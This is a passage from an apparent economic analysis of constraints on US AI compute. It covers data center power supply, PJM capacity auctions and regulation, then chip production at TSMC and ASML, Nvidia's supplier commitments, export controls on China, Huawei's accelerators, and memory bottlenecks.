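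The need for reliability used to make on-site power too expensive. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A grid can spread the cost of spare plants across millions of customers, but a single site has to pay for all its own. AI companies now accept more interruptions. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99%, or up to 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. That saves about $1 billion per gigawatt.

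Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power plants to supply well over half of new US data center capacity from 2028 onward. Most developers planning these plants aim to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections are often delayed until around 2030. Most of the plants are meant to supply power until the grid connection is ready, though Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the grid.

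Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power, about 90 gigawatts in total. In July 2026, four were operating and six were under construction, and most of the 90 gigawatts was still only planned. The energy investor Jigar Shah expects much of the rest never to be built. However, engines and fuel cells are quick to install, so a project due in 2028 may not need to be under construction in 2026.

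Plants that are already running have had problems. In July, the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the data center switched to diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already polluting the air. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment.

### Using less power at the peak

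Grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. This is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, the lost rent would be about $25 million per gigawatt each year, far less than the value of connecting earlier. Patel estimates that there would be room for about 200 gigawatts, assuming enough batteries and rarely used power plants to cover the peaks.

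Not all data centers do this, partly for technical reasons. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that the power drawn by AI servers can already swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and that operators increasingly need batteries to smooth these swings. Some kinds of work are also easier to move than others. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, advisers to the US Energy Department think companies could send some inference to regions with spare power, but still see a need for new plants.

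Regulation is at least as much of an obstacle. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states, including Virginia, wanted to let large users connect without bringing new capacity if they agreed to cut their power use ahead of emergencies. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, rejected the plan. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC thought the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. That same month, unusually warm weather and plant maintenance left PJM so short of power that the Energy Department issued an emergency order.

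In Texas, by contrast, the grid operator, ERCOT, introduced rules in July 2026 that let a 1,000-megawatt site connect if it generates most of its own power and never draws more than, for example, 100 megawatts from the grid. A site without its own plant can also connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its power draw when the transmission lines are full. The same equipment would work in PJM's territory, so for now the two regions differ mainly in their rules.

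### Turbine makers and their backlogs

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make the large gas turbines. The Power Bill's *AI Power Demand and the US Generation Build-Out*, an unsigned research report, says that all three companies are sold out until about 2029 or 2030 and that prices are approaching $600 per kilowatt. Even if that price doubled, the turbines for a 1.25-gigawatt plant would cost only $750 million more, about a month's rent on the compute it powers.

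Some of the gain from the turbine shortage has gone to early buyers instead of manufacturers. Patel says that some people saw the shortage coming between 2023 and 2025, reserved turbines, and can now charge a premium to data centers that need power quickly. Their places in the production queue became valuable in the same way as old contracts for accelerators. Large technology companies are also paying well ahead, and part of Google's capital spending in 2026 is deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

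It isn't clear how long the turbine makers' advantage will last. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that buyers got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared, and they report a surge in turbines available for resale. SemiAnalysis has warned that orders for gas turbines might temporarily peak, partly because data centers can use engines and fuel cells instead. The production function in the previous section would predict a weaker position for the owner of a scarce input that is fairly easy to replace. Transformers and other grid equipment have no such replacement, and SemiAnalysis expects demand for them to accelerate.

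### How PJM buys capacity

Power plants in PJM's territory earn money by selling electricity and by promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys these promises in a capacity auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price paid to every accepted seller.

Suppose PJM needs 100 megawatts. One owner offers 60 megawatts at $30 per megawatt per day, another offers 30 at $100, and a third offers 20 at $250. PJM needs half of the third owner's capacity, so all three get $250. If a planned data center then adds 15 megawatts to the forecast, there is no longer enough capacity, and the price rises to the maximum the regulator allows. The real rules are more gradual and let PJM buy somewhat less when capacity is expensive. The first owner's costs haven't changed, so the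 increase is scarcity rent.

Something similar has happened on a much larger scale in PJM's auctions. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The three auctions since then have all ended at the maximum allowed price. In the latest, held in July 2026 for the year beginning June 2028, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day, for a total of $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). This was 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs to keep the risk of a shortage down to one event in ten years. PJM will still have a reserve of 14.7%, so it expects thinner margins rather than certain blackouts.

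This auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, even though high prices are supposed to attract new plants. One reason is that PJM held it less than two years before the capacity was due, and a new gas plant takes at least four. The auction also fixes the price for only one year, which gives little assurance to someone financing a plant that will run for decades. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concludes that the system brings in neither new capacity nor cuts in demand (quoted in Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

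The price does little to discourage data centers either. A site that needs 1.25 gigawatts would pay about $150 million a year for capacity at the July price, or 1.5% of what its compute rents for. PJM's own simulation, cited in Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, suggests that without the maximum the price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion. That would have added only about $100 million to the data center's yearly costs. But in the simulation, the maximum reduced payments to power plant owners by $13.3 billion, so FERC's decision to allow it was worth a great deal to other customers.

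Data centers caused much of the increase, though people disagree on how much. PJM's independent market monitor attributes to them $6.3 billion of the July total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions, according to Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM's methods for part of the increase. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

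PJM wants to fill the gap with a one-time purchase of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of up to $555. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* reports that FERC accepted most of the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until the end of February 2027, mainly because of disagreement over who should pay. PJM filed a revised version in October and hopes to start on March 1, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

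The shortfall may be much smaller by then. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts. If they are right, about nine tenths of the shortage was demand that utilities no longer expect in time. Customers are still committed to paying prices based on the old forecasts. For this reason, consumer advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone the next auction, scheduled for December 9 to 15. PJM opposes a delay because it has already fallen short twice.

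### Market producers and regulated utilities

Who gets the higher price depends on how the law treats the seller. Companies such as Constellation, NRG and Talen own power plants and sell at market prices. A plant credited with 1,000 megawatts earned about $10.6 million in PJM capacity payments for the year starting in June 2024. It would earn $119 million at the July 2026 price without producing any more electricity.

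Despite the high capacity price, Constellation's shares had fallen 31% since January by September 30, NRG's 42% and Talen's 21%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CEG, NRG, TLN Stocks In Spotlight*. A high capacity price doesn't help shares if investors had expected a higher one. Investors also have to guess what regulators will do. The shares fell again when FERC suspended PJM's purchase, a decision that an analyst at TD Cowen said created acute uncertainty.

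For a regulated utility, by contrast, regulators set rates to cover its costs plus a permitted return on the money it has invested in lines, substations and sometimes power plants. PECO, for example, passes the cost of supply on to its customers without a markup, so a higher capacity price raises their bills but not its profit, which grows mainly through new construction.

Regulation also affects who benefits from a scarce grid connection. A utility can't normally auction one to the highest bidder, even though connecting a year earlier may be worth billions of dollars to a data center's owner. Much of that value goes instead to whoever applied early or already owned a site with a connection. The utility gets little of it, so it has less reason to hurry. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that stronger market incentives would make utilities take more risks, but that regulators would struggle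 to provide those incentives while protecting households from a bad bet on AI.

The effect on households has varied so far. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found average prices tended to be lower in states where electricity use grew, since more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. But in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers.

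### Permits, opposition and labor

A power project that has money, turbines and a customer can still fail if it is refused a permit. Since 2020, developers in PJM's territory have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of power projects that already had signed connection agreements. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this largely to permit refusals, late equipment and financing that fell through. Permits accounted for 29% of the changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23%. Some of the apparent shortage of equipment is therefore a permitting problem.

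On-site power avoids the grid queue, but it needs its own permits and often a gas pipeline. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Axios reports that the rejection could delay the project for years. A plant next to the data center also brings noise and exhaust closer to neighbors. Residents near the Virginia site complained of burning lungs when its diesel generators were running. In a June 2026 report, The Economist counted at least 20 data center projects canceled in the United States in a single quarter.

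If a developer refused in one place can build elsewhere, the country doesn't lose that much capacity. Patel thinks most can, because rural Texas, Wyoming and New Mexico have plenty of land and less red tape. Project Jupiter shows that building in New Mexico isn't always easy, though. Moving also takes time, and the new site may have no power line or pipeline.

Patel takes the shortage of workers more seriously. Around 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would need over 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. He expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and builders to respond by ordering whole sections of data centers from factories in Asia, so that workers on site only have to connect them.

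### Is power holding back AI in the United States?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* predicted that power would be the first limit on larger training runs, followed by chips. Epoch AI's researchers have since become less concerned about power. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in a December 2025 essay that it is less of a bottleneck than people think, and Ostrovsky concluded in July 2026 that US supply will probably keep up. US generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and real electricity prices have barely changed since the early 2000s. This suggests the country stopped adding power because it didn't need more, rather than because it couldn't. Companies that can afford the chips can also pay high prices for electricity.

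Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov reach a similar conclusion about the recent past, using a model summarized in AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026). At 2024 levels, US AI systems produced about 125 tokens (small pieces of text) per person per day, while the available electricity would have allowed about 44,500. They expect power to matter more by 2028. The 2024 comparison also relies on a national total of electricity, which doesn't help a data center that can't get connected to the grid.

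CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on US compute. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) treats usable capacity as the smaller of the power delivered to AI and the power that the installed chips could draw. It describes the United States as short of power and China as short of chips. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that utilities can't get enough power for data centers, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, expects 13 of its 23 regions to face shortfalls over the next decade.

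Patel, one of the most confident skeptics, co-wrote the SemiAnalysis forecast that the US grid will run out of spare capacity by 2027, but he expects on-site plants to supply the rest of the power needed. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether the 90 gigawatts of planned on-site power will be built. RAND, a research organization, expects planned additions to provide about 82 gigawatts after retirements and other adjustments, 49 of them on site. But most of the new grid capacity is in Texas, and TechRepublic notes that other regions could gain little capacity or even lose some.

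In a capability explosion that lasts only a year or two, new transmission lines and large gas plants would arrive too late, though small turbines like those at Colossus 1 might be ready in time. Existing grid connections would be especially valuable, because their owners could replace old accelerators with ones that do more work per watt without needing more power.

Rental prices suggest that chips were harder to get in 2026 than the electricity to run them. If power were the tighter limit, owners would be removing their oldest chips to free electricity for newer ones, and the old chips would be cheap to rent. Instead, rents rose in 2026 even for chips as old as the A100. This evidence isn't conclusive, because older buildings often can't cool the newest racks, so owners might keep old chips there even if power were scarce.

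## Chip production

TSMC's customers also say that chips are harder to get than power. In January 2026, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told investors that he had asked cloud companies whether they had enough electricity for their planned data centers. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, they answered that they had been working on power for five or six years and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Customers have an obvious reason to tell a supplier this, but their claim is consistent with the rising rents for old accelerators. Increasing chip production takes years because the work passes through a chain of companies, and some steps depend on a single company.

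### How an accelerator is made

The first step is design. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators, and Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into chips that a factory can make. A competitor would need to copy more than the chip design, because the quality of the whole system matters as much as the chip. Patel compares Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which TSMC makes with the same process. When racks of each serve the models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second, the Blackwell rack does about 20 times as much work. Much of the difference comes from the way the chips connect to each other. Programmers also rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented.

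TSMC then prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography tool projects the pattern of one layer onto the wafer from a mask, a kind of stencil. Other machines remove or deposit material to follow the pattern, clean the wafer and prepare it for the next layer. A 3-nanometer wafer needs thousands of these steps and about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV tools. ("3-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation, not the size of every feature.) Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers, or the wires miss the parts they are meant to connect.

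Few companies can afford to compete in making advanced chips. According to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC had spent $167 billion on capital investment and $30 billion on research over the previous five years. Samsung and Intel also own EUV tools, but Stratechery points out that it takes years to get a chip working on a new process. A customer who switches to save a few dollars per chip risks a late or faulty product.

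The third step is packaging. An EUV tool exposes a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, so a single piece of silicon can't be much larger than that. Accelerators now need more than one piece. Nvidia's B200 joins two, and its Rubin Ultra will join four. TSMC mounts the pieces side by side with the HBM on a shared base, using a method called CoWoS. The company already mass-produces packages five times the size of the exposed rectangle, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its October earnings call. Wei doubts that anyone else can do this. CoWoS was the main bottleneck in AI chips a few years ago, but Patel considers it much simpler than making the chips themselves, and TSMC was able to expand it faster.

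Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn put the packaged chips on circuit boards and assemble them into servers and racks. This is the easiest step for a newcomer to enter, but it depends on a supply of circuit boards. Many of Nvidia's boards come from China, and one of its largest suppliers is the Chinese company Victory Giant.

### The machine behind the finest layers

An EUV tool makes its light by dropping tiny beads of tin and hitting each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and the third makes it give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors guide the light to the mask and then to the wafer, since ordinary lenses would absorb it. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, with accelerations Patel puts at nine times gravity, and the tool has to control their positions to less than a nanometer.

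The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each tool by Patel's count. At 65 tools a year, that is fewer than 1,200 mirrors. A small defect in any of them can ruin the image. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, all so specialized that the company can't quickly train more. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and rebuilds and tests it there. The whole process takes many months.

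In March 2026, Patel expected ASML's output to grow slowly until the end of the decade. ASML's plans have since become more ambitious. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it could make around 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) converts these percentages into numbers of tools.

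| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML's figures and plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 44 |
| 2026 | About 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | – | About 110, if the second increase goes ahead |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | – |

Patel's forecast for 2026 was slightly too high, but ASML may pass 100 tools about two years earlier than he thought. In October, ASML said that even this wouldn't meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to expand further. Some customers already want to order for 2030.

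The number of tools in use grows more slowly than ASML's annual output, because each year's output joins a large existing stock. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools at the start of this period. If they had 275, ASML's plans would bring the total to 340 at the end of 2026, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028, or growth of about 25% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. To keep that up, the industry would have to double the AI computing power it gets from each tool every year, through better chip designs, faster tools or a larger share of tool time for AI.

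Faster tools will help a little. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, can process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. ASML also sells upgrades for tools already in factories, which add capacity sooner than a new tool or building could. Its service and upgrade business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than ASML had forecast.

### Making AI chips with older equipment

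If EUV tools limit production, chipmakers could go back to processes that need few or none of them. Patel's interviewer suggests making accelerators on TSMC's older 7-nanometer lines, which produced the A100. For the same type of calculation, a Blackwell chip is only a few times as fast as an A100, and part of that gain comes from a better design that engineers could reuse.

Patel thinks that this might happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but that the loss would be larger than the comparison suggests. A chip made on an older process holds fewer transistors, so a large model has to spread over more chips. Data moves between chips far more slowly than within one, and the losses add up. Old factories are therefore a poor substitute for new ones.

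TSMC has also given AI chips capacity that phones and personal computers used to take. Patel believes this source is nearly used up, since Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. TSMC's results partly support him. Smartphones brought in 32% of its revenue at the end of 2025 and 21% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. But total revenue grew so much that smartphone revenue fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. Most of TSMC's recent growth has come from sources other than capacity taken from phones, and phone makers still account for about a fifth of its revenue, so AI companies could try to outbid them for the capacity they still use.

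### Why suppliers expand cautiously

The chip shortage of 2026 goes back to decisions TSMC made years earlier. It invested heavily in 2021, during the pandemic shortage, but cut its capital spending in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off after the release of ChatGPT. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build. He expected the money TSMC spent in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

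Chipmakers have been through many booms that ended in a glut. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs are for buildings and machines, which the owner pays for whether or not anyone orders chips. When TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" and that a mistake would be a disaster for the company. He spent months asking his customers, and their customers, whether the demand was real.

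A rough calculation suggests that fear of idle factories doesn't fully explain why TSMC is slow to build more. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC kept about $66 of every $100 in sales after production costs. If a new factory did equally well and all its production costs were fixed, it would make $66 when full and lose $34 when empty, for every $100 of possible sales. TSMC would then break even with only a one-in-three chance of filling it. The real break-even chance is higher, because new processes start out with lower margins and a glut would push down the prices of everything else TSMC sells. TSMC also loses little by waiting, because customers it can't serve have almost nowhere else to go and come back the following year.

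Stratechery concludes that TSMC has moved its risk onto the cloud companies. If TSMC builds too little capacity, the cloud companies lose the revenue that the missing chips would have earned, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. Stratechery argues that TSMC will take more risk only if Samsung or Intel becomes a serious competitor, and that the cloud companies should pay to make that happen.

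Since then TSMC has become bolder, even though no new rival has emerged. It raised its spending plan for 2026 to $60–64 billion, and in October it had nearly 25 building projects under way. Wei said he didn't want to leave business to others. A 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, which TSMC announced in October, should start mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. Epoch AI estimated that a chip factory takes four to five years, though TSMC may have been preparing for some time before the announcement. The company may also spend less than it plans. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach even $60 billion it would need to spend 40% more in the last quarter than in the third.

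According to Patel, AI developers know how much compute they need, but Nvidia builds a little less than that, and each supplier further back plans for less again. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each prepare for 90% of what their customer asks for, Zeiss prepares for only 66% of what the AI developers want, even though none of the four was especially pessimistic. When the suppliers raise their forecasts, the one furthest from the AI developers usually takes longest to catch up.

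### How Nvidia got ahead of Google at TSMC

When TSMC can't serve everyone, it considers more than price in choosing customers. It prefers those with steady long-term demand, and Patel says that for this reason it would rather make general-purpose processors for Amazon than AI chips. It also looks for firm commitments. Nvidia placed large, early orders that it couldn't cancel or return. TSMC then asked makers of memory and circuit boards whether they could support that many accelerators, and found that Nvidia had arranged this too.

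Google was slower. Patel reconstructs what happened from data about wafer orders and data centers. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic, a competitor of Google's, saw that it would need more compute and arranged to buy about a million of Google's latest TPUs. Within six weeks, Google raised its orders several times and had to explain the sudden increases to TSMC. Soon afterward, Google's own AI products became much more popular, and its executives wanted still more chips. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Google now has to fill some of its data centers with Nvidia's chips, although its own would suit it better.

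Nvidia also benefited from good timing. Apple used to take most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity but is moving to the newer 2-nanometer process. Patel's interviewer cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia will have over 70% of 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

Since then Nvidia has extended the same strategy to other suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. Nvidia attributed the latest increase, from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It has also made agreements with several packaging companies besides TSMC, and may pay suppliers in advance so that they can expand faster. These contracts give Nvidia control over factories it doesn't own, but they are also a large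 risk, because Nvidia would still have to pay if demand for accelerators fell. The $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases at the level of its third-quarter production costs, which were about $29 billion.

### Revenue and margins along the chain

The three main companies fared differently in their latest quarters, which end in September 2026 for TSMC and ASML and in October for Nvidia. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs.

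| Company | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 59.5% |
| ASML | $13.1 billion | 57.5% | 51.6% |

From these figures, Nvidia had about $87 billion left after production costs, nearly three times as much as TSMC and more than eleven times as much as ASML. Not all of this is scarcity rent, because all three companies also have to pay for research, and some of Nvidia's income is a reward for better products. But Nvidia's research and other overheads were small by comparison, with reported operating expenses of only $9.2 billion.

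The companies furthest from the customer are therefore the hardest to replace and earn the least. However, margins have recently risen much more at TSMC and ASML than at Nvidia. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter because its components cost more and it is honoring orders accepted at older prices. It plans to raise prices in its next fiscal year but expects its margin to recover only partly, to 72–73%. Some of the income from scarce chips seems to be moving from Nvidia to its suppliers, especially the memory makers.

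It is less clear how much TSMC has raised its prices. The company describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". In March 2026 Patel thought it wasn't charging more, but Stratechery has written that it was. The higher margin could be due at least partly to TSMC's factories being fuller and more productive than they were a year ago.

### Why ASML has charged less than it could

Patel calls ASML one of the most generous companies in the world because it hasn't used its monopoly in EUV tools to raise prices sharply. Early tools cost roughly €100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*. The 17 that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about €240 million ($270 million) each, but they are also much faster and more precise. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV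 machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* that prices have closely followed the number of wafers a tool can process. This suggests that customers got much of the improvement in precision for free.

ASML could probably have charged far more. Doubling the price of all 65 tools in 2026 would have added about $17.6 billion, more than a third of the company's expected revenue for the year. Customers would have complained but could have afforded it, since by Patel's estimate, EUV tools worth $1.2 billion can print the chips for a new $50 billion data center every year.

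ASML says it wants to be fair. MBI Deep Dives' *ASML 2Q'26* (2026) quotes managers saying early in 2026 that they don't set prices according to "the squeeze" their customers are in. They set prices by what a tool is worth to customers, charge processor and memory makers the same, and expect customers to keep paying those prices in bad years. Such restraint can also be good business. Taiwan and South Korea account for 63% of ASML's equipment sales, so it depends heavily on TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. It needs them to share their plans and to buy its next generation of tools, called High-NA. TSMC doesn't intend to use these in production until around 2030, and a customer that felt exploited could wait even longer.

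ASML changed course in July 2026, when Dassen told analysts that the high prices of AI chips had made its tools more valuable and that it could capture more of that value, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML raises tool prices on soaring chip ASPs*. TSMC reportedly resisted. But customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *ASML has room to raise prices, CFO says*, so they weren't in a strong position to bargain. By October, ASML had finished price talks with its largest customers. The new prices will start to affect its income in 2027 and have their full effect from 2028, because customers order tools so far ahead.

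When ASML charges less than it could, AI compute doesn't necessarily become cheaper, because the number of chips stays the same in the short run. The money goes instead to a company closer to the customer, which helps explain why Nvidia's margin is so high even though it depends on two suppliers that nobody can replace. If ASML charges more, TSMC or Nvidia will probably lose more than AI users will.

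### Governments as controllers

A government can decide who gets chips without owning a factory. US and Dutch export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV tools and ASML's more advanced DUV tools, which use deep ultraviolet light and print coarser patterns than EUV tools do. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, but the United States also has strong leverage because ASML makes two components there: the light source, in San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask, in Connecticut.

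The controls still allow a lot of trade. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China, mostly from equipment for making older types of chips. Much of that income depends on which sales governments allow, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could change that.

Controls on finished chips have been less stable. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker accelerator, to comply with US rules for China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that after new US restrictions in 2025, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter, with none sold in China. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%.

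The US government's 25% share of these sales is a scarcity rent that it collects only for giving permission, and it could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which Nvidia exports three million H200s to China in 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost $90 billion, and the government would receive $22.5 billion. But Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no revenue from data center accelerators in China. Taking a share of sales also gives the government a reason to allow them, which may conflict with the security aims of the export controls.

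The Council opposes such sales. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stratechery would instead sell China chips and let Chinese companies order from TSMC, but ban the export of chipmaking equipment, so that China stays dependent on Taiwan's factories. It argues that China would have a strong reason to destroy those factories if the United States alone had access to decisive AI.

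China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could stop most of the world's production of advanced accelerators, and no other country could replace that production for years. This makes Taiwan unusually important to its allies, and its government wants TSMC to keep the newest processes in Taiwan. TSMC has started mass production of 2-nanometer chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. It is also expanding quickly in Arizona, where its second factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and it is considering expanding to Texas. But as of early 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and TSMC was applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in the United States.

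### Huawei and the limits of abundant power

China can add electricity much faster than the United States, so it is a good test of what power is worth without enough chips. Huawei, the country's leading designer of accelerators, runs one of China's largest AI data centers, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and as much compute as 81,000 H100s. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that this was only about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

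Huawei's chips also use more power for the same work. The Horinger figures imply 2.1 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100, while a real H100 needs about 1.4, including its share of the server and network. This matters little where electricity is plentiful. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 0.7 kilowatts cost about 4 cents an hour, compared with the $2.40 that AI developers were paying to rent an H100. Abundant power lets Huawei get by with inefficient chips, but doesn't give it more of them. Connecting a gigawatt a year sooner could be worth billions of dollars to a company with accelerators waiting in a warehouse, but almost nothing to one with no chips to plug in.

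The gap in total production is even wider than the gap between single sites. Total production is the better comparison because a country could have many small sites. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects this to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Without EUV tools, Huawei has to use 5- to 7-nanometer-class processes. It hopes to fit in more transistors by stacking circuits, but the first accelerator to use this technique isn't due until 2030.

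Chinese chips can still be useful for leading models despite these estimates. In December 2026, TechNode reported a statement by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running other popular models and starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. A Huawei executive has made the broader claim that Chinese companies have largely overcome the US restrictions.

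Both sides could be partly right. DeepSeek's experience is evidence that Huawei's chips and software are good enough to serve customers, while Epoch AI's estimates are about how many chips Huawei can make. Quality may matter more in the long run, because developers who adapt their software to Huawei's chips weaken the advantage that Nvidia gets from CUDA, and export controls give them a strong reason to do it. For now, Huawei makes too few accelerators to put much pressure on Nvidia's prices outside China.

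That could change if China learns to build its own lithography tools. All its 7-nanometer production still uses DUV tools from ASML. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make its own DUV tools, perhaps around 100 a year, and have working EUV tools that it can't yet mass-produce. ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production. A capability explosion in the next few years would therefore run almost entirely on chips from the existing supply chain. If it came around 2035, Patel sees no reason why China couldn't have caught up.

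## Memory and data transfer

An accelerator with plenty of electricity can still sit idle most of the time, because it calculates much faster than data can reach it. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't fit on the chip, so they are stored beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and have to be moved to the chip whenever it needs them. Chips also wait when they exchange results with neighboring chips, with machines at the other end of the building, or with another site. Memory has produced some of the largest profits of the AI boom. In their latest quarters, the three main memory makers together earned more than twice as much as Nvidia.

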